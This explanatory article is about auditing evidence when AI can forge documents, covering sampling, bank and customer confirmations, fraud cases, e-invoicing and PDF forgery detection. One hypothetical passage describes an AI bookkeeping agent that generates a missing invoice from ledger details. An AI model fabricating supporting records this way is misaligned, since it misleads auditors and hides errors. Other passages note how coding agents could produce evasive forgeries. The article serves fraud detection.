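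When companies can forge documents on demand, auditors also lose one of the more useful results of a sample, the missing document. Under ISA (UK) 530, an auditor who cannot test an item in any suitable way must treat it as a misstatement. The PCAOB adds that she should consider what the missing document implies about the integrity of managers and staff. An honest company that has lost two invoices out of 59 has to admit it, even though a company with false entries can now forge every document it lacks. Honest companies are therefore newly tempted to "replace" lost invoices, just as employees replace lost taxi receipts.

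The remedy is to make the company commit to its documents before anyone knows which ones the auditor will choose. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol for this, designed mainly for private tests of AI models but with compliance sampling listed among its uses. The company calculates a hash of every file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that the company does not control publishes a random number, which determines the sample. If the company then hands over an altered file, its hash will not match the registered one. If the company registered a hash for a file it had not yet written, it will have no matching file to hand over when that item is selected.

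The company must also have no control over the random draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of a company's 1,000 files are bad, a 10% sample misses all ten 35% of the time. If the company can secretly draw five samples and show only the best one, it escapes detection 88% of the time.

An auditor can get much of the benefit without cryptography by copying the whole invoice archive before she chooses her sample. A few thousand PDFs fit on a memory stick. Neither method exposes a forgery made before the company handed over the files or registered their hashes. Karamuk and colleagues say their figures are chances of selecting a bad item, which become chances of detection only if the reviewer recognises the defect. Fixing the files in advance would force the company to make 315 forgeries instead of three, which was a serious obstacle when each one took half an hour in a photo editor.

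### Small claims and large sales

A hypothetical company has 20,000 expense claims of $100 each and $50 million of sales across 10,000 invoices. Employees invented 5% of the claims, worth $100,000 in total, and managers invented three sales of $800,000 each.

A random sample of 59 claims would probably include some of the false ones. For the sales, random sampling would be almost useless, because even 100 invoices chosen at random have only a 3% chance of including any of the three false ones. Auditors therefore often sample by monetary value. They treat each dollar as an item, select dollars, and inspect the invoices that contain them. If they select 100 dollars spaced evenly across $50 million, they select one in every $500,000, so an $800,000 invoice is certain to be included. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors likewise examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting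 sampling risk, such as one that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself.

All three false sales are now in the auditor's sample, so a larger sample can't help her. If she has a 10% chance of recognising each one as false, independently of the others, she finds at least one 27% of the time. If the same tool made all three, and her check catches either all of that tool's forgeries or none, her chance is 10%.

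Selecting one dollar in every $500,000 would pick only four of the expense claims, with a 19% chance of including a false one. That interval is sensible for an external auditor, because $100,000 is usually immaterial in a company of this size. The company's own reviewers care more about the claims, and should sample them separately, giving each claim an equal chance of selection.

Even then, sampling works only if false claims are fairly common. If one claim in 1,000 is false, the reviewers need to check about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of finding a false one, assuming they recognise it. If they recognise only one in ten of the false claims they check, they need about 30,000, more than the company has. Checking all 20,000 would give them an 88% chance of exposing at least one of the 20 false claims, but would leave most of the others undiscovered.

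Managers could try to hide a large false total by splitting it into small amounts. According to the SEC, HealthSouth knew that its auditors questioned additions to a site's assets only above a certain sum, and kept each false entry below it. Splitting the total can evade a fixed threshold, but it doesn't defeat random selection by value. If the managers split their $2.4 million of false sales into 2,400 invoices of $1,000, selecting 100 dollars at random would pick about five of the forged invoices. At a detection rate of 0.1, the auditor's chance of exposing at least one would rise from 27% to 38%, because she would examine more forgeries.

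Sampling by value also lets an auditor express the effect of forgery in money. In an example from Hendriks (2004), an auditor samples 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million and can accept up to €40,000 of error. Each sampled euro represents €10,000. If she finds no errors, the usual 95% upper limit on the total error is about three times that, or €30,000, so she can accept the account. One completely false item would raise the limit to 4.75 times, or €47,500, and she could not accept it. But if she recognises only one forgery in ten, the limit is about €300,000 even when she finds no errors.

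### Books kept by AI software

Some companies now use AI to record their transactions. Bacudo reports that the AICPA's October 2026 practice aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI, and to distinguish AI from standard automation. An ordinary program applies the same rule to every invoice, so a few tests can cover many entries, but a language model may handle two similar invoices differently, so the auditor has to sample more of them.

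The startup Penrose Labs built a test called AccountingBench, in which language models had to close the books of a real business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* cites it as evidence that such models are not suited to accurate accounting. Models improve quickly, so that verdict may not hold for the latest ones, but an auditor can measure the error rate of whatever software a company uses by comparing a sample of its entries with documents from outside the company. If the software recorded a $4,000 bill twice, for example, the auditor would find only one invoice in the supplier's emails.

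The sample loses its value if the same software can create the supporting documents. Suppose the company tells its AI agent that every entry must have an invoice attached. The agent finds none for the second $4,000 entry, so it generates one from the ledger details, and the invoice will always match the entry. The detection rate for such errors is close to zero, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. This example is hypothetical, but the practice aid lists hallucinations among the risks.

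For such a company, the auditor needs to know which files arrived from outside and which the software produced. She can then sample the incoming emails and supplier uploads, before the agent has processed them, and trace them to the ledger to test whether the software recorded real invoices correctly. For entries with no incoming file, she needs evidence from another source.

### What document sampling can still show

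Honest errors are as easy to find as they were before 2025. If a clerk types $9,600 instead of $6,900, the supplier's genuine invoice shows the right amount, and nobody has tried to hide the difference. The detection rate is close to 1, so a sample of 59 items provides about as much assurance as the formula gives with d = 1. The same is true of purchases recorded in the wrong year or charged to the wrong department.

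A sample can still show whether staff follow the company's procedures. To test whether a manager approved each payment, the auditor looks for the approval in the payment system's log. The PCAOB's sample of 60 items works for this as long as the people who request payments can't write to that log. The PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be properly authorised, so the test is better evidence of how well the company controls its spending than of whether any one purchase happened.

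Contradictions between documents can expose forgeries, but only where the forger has made a mistake. Suppose 5% of entries were false and an auditor noticed contradictions as often as Ren and colleagues' reviewers did. She would need to sample about 150 items if each forged document contradicted itself, and about 930 if it contradicted only another document. These sample sizes are only rough illustrations because there were just three reviewers. None of them noticed that account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements, which a program could have compared instantly.

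Random sampling is a poor way to find contradictions between documents. An auditor can notice that two invoices share a number only if she has both, and if she selects 1% of the invoices at random, the chance of getting a particular pair is about one in 10,000. She is more likely to spot repeated numbers, overlapping dates and changed bank details if she chooses a few suppliers and reads every invoice from each. HealthSouth's altered invoice was made from a genuine one for the same asset at another site, and an auditor who had read both could have noticed that the company had bought the asset only once.

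## Records that do not pass through the person being checked

An auditor can avoid relying on a forger's mistakes by getting a record from someone other than the person being checked, such as the bank that holds the money or the tax authority that registered the invoice. She still depends on the record reaching her unaltered and on its author being honest. In several large frauds, managers defeated this kind of check by controlling who answered the auditor's questions.

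### Asking the bank or the customer

External confirmation is evidence that an auditor gets directly from a third party rather than through the audited company. She might ask a bank for the company's year-end balance, or ask a customer how much it owes the company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor must choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies herself. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, she has to ask the bank to resend it to her.

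The standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, according to the PCAOB. For cash and for money owed by customers, auditors must either send confirmations or look directly at information that the outside party holds.

If a confirmation request states a balance and asks the bank to agree, a busy clerk may sign without checking. A blank form, which the bank has to fill in, gives better evidence but brings fewer replies. Some requests ask for an answer only if the customer disagrees with the stated amount. The PCAOB doesn't accept these as the only evidence, since silence proves little and an invented customer would never disagree.

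Confirmation can also reveal what a company has left out of its accounts. An auditor who writes to a bank about a deposit can ask about loans and guarantees too, and may find an unrecorded loan that vouching would miss.

If past experience suggests that asking customers is not feasible because they rarely reply, the auditor may instead rely on outside documents that the company received, such as purchase orders, shipping papers and contracts. The company hands these over, so it could alter or fake them, which is the risk that confirmation is meant to avoid. The PCAOB also allows auditors to check whether customers later paid. Payments are harder to fake if the auditor can see who sent the money.

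### What confirmation does to the sample size

With 5% of entries false and a detection rate of 0.1, an auditor needs 598 items for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Suppose she also contacts the supplier behind each sampled invoice, and the replies expose 90% of the forgeries that her inspection misses. Her new detection rate is:

d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91

She now needs only 65 invoices. Examining and confirming them at 20 minutes each takes about 22 hours. Inspecting 598 invoices without contacting anyone would take about 50 hours, even at five minutes each.

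Nearly all of the gain comes from the supplier's answer. If the auditor skipped the inspection and relied on confirmations that exposed 90% of the false entries, she would need 66 items instead of 65. Inspecting the invoices may still help her decide what to ask.

The 90% is an assumption, and it requires every supplier to reply. If only 60% reply and she has to rely on the documents for the rest, the detection rate falls to 0.586 and the sample rises to 101, which is still far better than inspection alone.

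A more serious problem arises if dishonest managers control the replies, because every confirmation may then fail at once. The auditor's detection rate would fall back to 0.1. If there is a 20% chance of this happening, the 65 items give her an overall chance of detecting the fraud of about 82%, not 95%.

### Parmalat and Peregrine

The accounts of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, included €3.95 billion that its subsidiary Bonlat supposedly held at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. According to an SEC complaint (2003), neither the account nor the money existed. Bonlat's auditors had relied on a forged confirmation.

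The forged letter was on the bank's stationery, listed three accounts and bore the signature of a bank employee. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reports that the auditor, Grant Thornton, apparently prepared the request, but that it was unclear whether the firm posted it or let Bonlat do so. Nine months after the date on the letter, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account. The bank answered the same day that Bonlat had none, according to CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*

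Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the American futures broker Peregrine Financial, deceived his auditor and regulators for nearly 20 years, using false bank statements to hide that he had taken customers' money. In a signed confession, reported in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* (2012), he described making them with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and printers. The real statements came to him by post, and he gave his accounting staff counterfeits within a few hours, so nobody else at the company ever saw a genuine one.

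Peregrine's auditor let the company's staff prepare her confirmation request and tell her where to send it. According to the CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, she mailed it to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. The false 2011 accounts overstated the company's position by more than $215 million.

The National Futures Association, the industry's own supervisor, mailed its requests itself but was also deceived, because it took the address from a letter that appeared to come from the bank. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, the association's president (Roth, 2012) told the US Senate that banks often use post office boxes for such requests, so the address did not look unusual.

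The association switched to an electronic confirmation system in the summer of 2012. Peregrine had to authorise its use, which Wasendorf did on 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving his confession. The association then had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million, though Peregrine had reported more than $190 million.

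The electronic system ended the fraud because Wasendorf could no longer decide where confirmation requests went. It did not need to recognise a forged statement. Auditors who use such a system still have to test its protection against interception, under AS 2310, and make sure that the company cannot override it.

### False documents from inside a bank

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 the banks told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that the account numbers did not match any accounts (Philstar, 2020). Both denied that Wirecard was a client.

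Bank employees had apparently helped with the deception. According to the Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, a marketing officer at BDO Unibank had fabricated a certificate for EY's German firm, and BDO dismissed the officer. A junior officer at the Bank of the Philippine Islands appeared to have helped create a false document, and that bank suspended the officer.

A real bank employee can give a false answer. An auditor reduces this risk by sending her request to the department that keeps the account records, using contact details from the bank's head office. A marketing officer in a branch, for example, may have access to the bank's stationery but no responsibility for its ledgers. For a balance as large as Wirecard's, the auditor could also ask two departments separately, or view the account on the bank's own system.

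EY called the Wirecard case an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and said that even the most robust audit procedures might not uncover it. Fortune (2020) also reported that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, said neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever held an escrow account with the bank. Asking the right person at OCBC could have revealed this, however many people took part in the fraud elsewhere.

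The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients in Germany for two years, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*.

### Customers with invented email domains

In August 2025 a group of lenders, including BlackRock's HPS Investment Partners, sued Bankim Brahmbhatt, the owner of several telecom companies. HPS had lent the companies about $430 million, roughly half of it financed by BNP Paribas, according to a Reuters report by Biswas. Brahmbhatt's companies had secured the loans with money that large phone companies supposedly owed them.

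The lenders allege that many, if not all, of those debts were invented. According to their complaint, as summarised by Nicholson in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*, emails confirming more than $26 million of debts came from false domains that resembled those of real customers. One used "belgacomics", while the real Belgian company uses "bics". When the lenders raised the problem, their auditor allegedly received more false emails.

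Brahmbhatt disputes the allegations, according to a statement from his lawyer reported by The American Bazaar. Bloomberg Law reported in *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025) that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were examining his companies in November 2025. HPS had a secured claim of about $552.7 million in the bankruptcy of one of those companies, according to Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion*.

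Eden writes in an opinion article, *The $430 Million Email*, that the lenders had outside firms check the borrower, with Deloitte running customer checks and CBIZ reviewing the accounts. But HPS sent its queries to addresses Brahmbhatt had supplied. Eden runs a company that sells software to firms that buy invoices, and his article favours their methods over those of private lenders. He acknowledges that only about 20% of invoice buyers keep verifying invoices throughout a relationship.

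An analyst at HPS eventually noticed one wrong domain, and checks of the others followed. A later investigation reportedly found that every customer email the companies had provided since 2023 was false (NE Herald, *From NY to Mauritius*).

The PCAOB lists three signs that somebody may have intercepted a confirmation: the reply comes from a different address, does not identify the sender, or does not include the original request. An impostor who receives the request at his own false domain can avoid all three. The auditor's best protection is to find the customer's address or telephone number independently. The same standard requires this as part of making sure that requests are properly addressed.

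Nothing in the complaint, as Nicholson summarises it, depends on AI. But a language model could now write each customer's replies in a different style, and a coding agent could build a convincing website for a customer that doesn't exist. An auditor who finds a company's website through an online search and calls the number on it may reach the forger. For an unfamiliar customer, she would do better to start with a company register or a tax authority's records.

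### Card and bank data

The record of a company-card payment goes straight from the card issuer to the employer, so an image model cannot help an employee change it. The record shows, for example, that a restaurant charged $64, but not what the employee bought. Some merchants, mostly those that sell to other businesses, also send a list of the items.

A purchase can be refunded after the payment is recorded. An employee could buy a $600 flight with her own card, claim the money from her employer and then cancel the ticket for a refund. The receipt and the record of the original payment would both be genuine. The employer would discover the refund only if it kept checking her card account or compared the claim with the airline's travel records.

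A data service can read payments directly from an employee's bank with her permission. That would support claims for purchases on personal cards, but sharing every payment would also show her employer her rent, medical bills and donations. An expense service could reveal less by sharing only the payment that matches the claim and any later refund.

Lenders can use the same kind of access to check an applicant's income. If the lender reads salary deposits directly from the bank, the applicant gains nothing by altering a PDF statement. The deposits might show that $6,000 arrived each month from the same account, but they don't prove that the sender employs the applicant. A friend's company could have sent the money and the applicant could have returned it.

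Continuous access to an account gives auditors more evidence than a balance on a single day. A company could borrow $10 million on 30 December and repay it on 2 January, and the bank would truthfully confirm the balance at year-end. A full list of payments would show the money arriving and leaving. After the Peregrine fraud, Roth described a proposed rule that would give supervisors view-only access to brokers' customer accounts. They could check any balance at any time, without asking the broker or the bank, and compare it with the broker's daily report.

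Access to bank records only works if the auditor reaches the real bank. Wasendorf forged online bank statements as well as paper ones, so a printout or screen shared by a manager is not enough. AS 2310 permits an auditor to view an account directly on the bank's secure website when she cannot get a confirmation. She should use her own computer and find the website herself. She also needs to know about every account, since a feed from some accounts reveals little about one the company has not disclosed.

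Bank data can also show real money moving for a false reason. According to Eden, Brahmbhatt's companies sent loan money through collection accounts so that it looked like customer payments. A lender who saw only the monthly total would think customers were paying. Eden argues that nobody can fabricate a wire from T-Mobile's own account, so the check has to identify the sender of each payment as well as the amount.

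### Invoices registered with a tax authority

In clearance e-invoicing, an invoice is valid only if the seller registers it with the tax authority as structured data or gets the authority's approval. Governments introduced these systems mainly to stop businesses evading value added tax (VAT). The seller submits named fields, such as the tax numbers, amounts and date, so any PDF of the invoice is only a copy, which a reader can check against the registered data.

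| Country or area | How the system works | Dates set by law |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | An authorised company checks and digitally stamps the invoice, which gets a unique identifier | 2014 |
| Italy | A government exchange checks the file and delivers it to the buyer | 2019 for most domestic sales between businesses |
| Poland | The finance ministry's system, KSeF, checks the file and assigns a number | 1 February 2026 for companies with sales above 200 million zloty, and 1 April 2026 for most others |
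| France | Accredited private platforms deliver the invoice and report its data to the tax authority | 1 September 2026 for large and medium-sized companies to issue, and for all to receive; 1 September 2027 for smaller ones to issue |
| European Union, sales between member states | Sellers issue electronic invoices and report the data to their tax authorities | 1 July 2030, with older national systems brought into line by 2035 |

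France's tax authority receives data on a sale from a platform, so an auditor with access to that data could compare it with the invoice. This is not clearance in the strict sense, because the authority does not approve each invoice before the buyer gets it.

A registration number printed on an invoice proves very little by itself. A Polish KSeF number contains the seller's tax number, the date, a string of characters and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the rest. A coding agent can produce a number in the right format with a correct checksum, so the auditor has to look up the invoice in the ministry's system, or scan the QR code on the invoice copy and check that it leads to the ministry's real website.

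If the invoice is in the ministry's register, the auditor knows that someone with access to the seller's account registered it for that buyer, date and amount. A finance director who later changes $40,000 to $400,000 on the PDF cannot change the registered invoice. If he waits until March to see which items the auditor picks, he cannot then create an invoice with a June registration date.

An auditor can also use the tax authority's invoice register to find purchases that the company has not recorded. If she gets a full list of invoices addressed to the company directly from the register, she can compare it with the ledger. A spreadsheet that the finance director exports and emails to her would be weaker evidence, because he could delete a row first.

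A valid registration does not prove that the goods or services were delivered. Mexico's tax authority publishes the names of thousands of companies that it presumes have issued invoices for transactions that never took place. Such an invoice can have a valid stamp and a genuine identifier, because the authorised company that stamps it checks the data, not whether a consultant gave the advice or a lorry carried the goods.

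The finance director who invents a design consultancy could therefore set up a real company and register its invoices. This takes more work than editing a PDF, because he has to find someone to act as its owner, get a tax number and leave the authorities a record of every sale. An auditor might notice that the consultancy was set up a month before its first invoice and has no other customers.

Inventing domestic sales can also create a tax bill. If the hypothetical company with three false sales of $800,000 each were in Poland, it would owe $552,000 in VAT on them at the standard rate of 23%, while forging the three invoices would cost a few cents. Managers could avoid the VAT by inventing foreign customers, because exports are normally free of it. A foreign buyer also may not appear in any register the auditor can search. The EU's 2030 rules will make it harder to invent sales between member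 states, but not sales outside the EU.

E-invoicing also doesn't stop a criminal from emailing a company to ask it to pay a real supplier's invoice into a new account. Poland has a separate public list of VAT-registered businesses and their bank accounts, so a clerk can check the new account number against it before paying. The US has no national system of registered invoices where an auditor could look up a sale between two American companies.

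### Signed receipts from tills

Some countries apply a similar idea to receipts. In Croatia, a till sends each sale to the tax authority, which returns an identifier for the till to print on the receipt. A customer can use the identifier to check that the authority has a record of the sale. If the connection fails, the shop can issue a receipt without the identifier and report the sale later, so a missing identifier does not prove forgery.

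In Austria, a security device attached to the till signs receipts. The signed data, which the receipt carries in a QR code, includes the till's number, the time, the amounts at each tax rate and a short code calculated from the previous receipt. If the shop later deletes a receipt or inserts another, the code in the next receipt no longer matches the one before it.

An employer could use this code to find a receipt on which an image model has changed only the total. If the employee claims €84 and the signed amounts add up to €24, the employer doesn't need to examine the digits for signs of AI. The forger could replace the QR code with one containing the new amount, but could not validly sign it without the key inside the till's security device.

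The signed code on an Austrian receipt does not identify the customer or list the dishes. An employee can claim a receipt that someone else left on a table, and its signature will be valid. A duplicate check would catch her only if the other diner submitted it to the same employer. The card payment would be better evidence that she paid. Austria designed the system to stop shops hiding sales. An employer can benefit from it only if its expense software reads the code and has the certificate needed to check the signature.

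### Digital signatures on PDFs

A bank can digitally sign a PDF statement without involving a tax authority. Its software calculates a hash of the contents and signs it with a private key. The reader's software uses the matching public key to check that the bank signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed contents since.

A signature is useful only if somebody checks who signed. A forger can sign a false statement with his own certificate, and the software may correctly report that the file has not changed since he signed it. He can also remove the signature by printing and scanning the statement. A lender that expects signed PDFs from a certain bank should refuse the scan and ask for the original file.

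Researchers have also found ways to change what a reader sees in a signed PDF while the software still reports a valid signature. In one method, the shadow attack, the forger hides alternative content in the file before the other party signs it, then makes that content visible afterwards. Shadow attacks threaten contracts more than bank statements, because customers do not normally prepare the statements that banks sign.

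### How an issuer normally builds its PDFs

Most PDFs have no signature, but the software that created them leaves consistent patterns in the file. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) used these patterns to check French sick-leave certificates, which online medical services send to patients as PDFs.

TrustPaper first builds a profile of an issuer from genuine files (20 in the published example). The profile records the fonts, the program listed in the metadata, whether there is a modification date, how many times changes have been saved to the file, and where the QR code leads. TrustPaper then compares each new file with the profile of its supposed issuer, because a feature that is suspicious for one issuer can be normal for another. For example, if a medical service always adds a signature after creating the PDF, a second saved version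 is not a sign of tampering.

Each departure from the profile has a score. The total is a weighted average of the scores from different checks, or 90% of the highest score if that is larger. TrustPaper treats a file as suspicious if its total is above 49 and as a forgery if it is above 69. In one test, the forger had changed the date with the design program Canva. The program's name in the metadata scored 85 and an unfamiliar font scored 65. The weighted average was 37.9, but 90% of 85 is 76.5, so TrustPaper classified the file as a forgery.

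Checks that used profiles of how each issuer normally builds its files flagged all 300 forgeries made with five fairly simple methods, and none of 60 genuine files. Without the profiles, the same checks gave every file, genuine or forged, a score of 49.5.

The perfect result is much weaker evidence than 300 separate successes would be. El Jakani and colleagues invented both issuers and created all the files themselves, because real certificates contain medical data. The rules also give the same answer every time, so all files made with the same method from the same issuer got the same result. In effect, the experiment tested ten kinds of forgery 30 times each. The researchers say it does not estimate how often TrustPaper would be right in real use.

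TrustPaper flagged none of the 60 files forged with a sixth method and gave them all a score of zero. The forger changed the date using a font already on the page, rewrote the whole file and restored the original metadata. Someone using a free online editor may not know how to do this, but a coding agent could probably do it if told to keep the file as close as possible to the original.

A profile is therefore useful mainly against careless forgers. Building one requires genuine files, which a lender could collect for a dozen large banks but not for thousands of small suppliers. When a bank updates its software, honest customers' statements may trigger false alarms until someone approves a new profile.

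### Recording a file's hash when it arrives

A company can make later forgery harder by recording a hash of every invoice on the day it arrives. The mail system calculates the hash and sends it to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the date and time. The service does not need to see the invoice. If an auditor later asks for the invoice, she calculates its hash again and compares it with the signed one.

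Karamuk and colleagues' protocol locks a company's files shortly before the auditor draws a sample, whereas timestamps lock each record when the transaction happens. With timestamps, a finance director can't invent June invoices the following March, after he knows what profit he needs. He would have to forge documents throughout the year, before he knew which other documents they would have to agree with.

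He might still create five versions of an invoice in June, timestamp them all and later show only the one that suits him. The company can prevent this by giving every hash a number in an unbroken sequence and linking it to one entry in the accounts. The auditor can then ask about hashes with no matching entry. An outside party must keep the list of hashes, because a timestamp from a server that the finance director controls is weak evidence.

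A timestamp proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that a supplier sent it. If an invoice was emailed, the original message can help show who sent it. Many mail servers digitally sign outgoing messages, which ties the text and attachments to the sender's domain. The company should check and store that signature when the email arrives, since the sender may later replace the key. An email from a false domain can still have a valid signature for that domain.

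### Purchases that leave no outside record

An employee who pays $30 in cash for a taxi may have only a handwritten receipt. There is no card payment to compare it with, the driver may be impossible to find, and most countries do not register such receipts. The employer can check that she was in the city and that $30 is a normal fare for the journey, but not whether she took the taxi.

Small and foreign suppliers are similarly hard to check. A market trader may keep poor records and ignore an auditor's letter. A foreign supplier may use a tax system that the auditor has no right to search, and she may not know which register or phone number to trust. If she treats every missing reply as a sign of fraud, she will suspect many honest companies just because they buy from small businesses.

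Collusion between a supplier and an employee defeats more of these checks than an AI-made fake could. Suppose a supplier does $60,000 of work, charges $90,000 and secretly gives half of the extra money to the purchasing manager. The supplier will confirm the invoice, register it with the tax authority and sign the PDF, and the bank will show that the company paid it, so every record is genuine. The bank and the tax authority have no information about what the work should have cost or how much was done. The auditor might still find the fraud by comparing the price with other suppliers' quotes or by asking the people who received the work how much there was.

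The effort needed to get outside records depends on what the auditor wants to check. At 20 minutes per account, an auditor can confirm a company's 12 bank accounts in about four hours, though the banks may charge fees. At the same rate, contacting the merchant behind each of 20,000 expense claims would take more than 6,600 hours. Card data can cover most such claims automatically, but the company first has to issue the cards and persuade employees to use them.

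Privacy limits how far companies and governments can extend these checks. A national invoice system gives the state, and anyone who breaks into it, a list of who buys from whom and at what price. Auditors also have to protect the bank data and customer lists they collect. An employer may reasonably accept an occasional fake receipt for a $95 dinner rather than read its employees' bank accounts.
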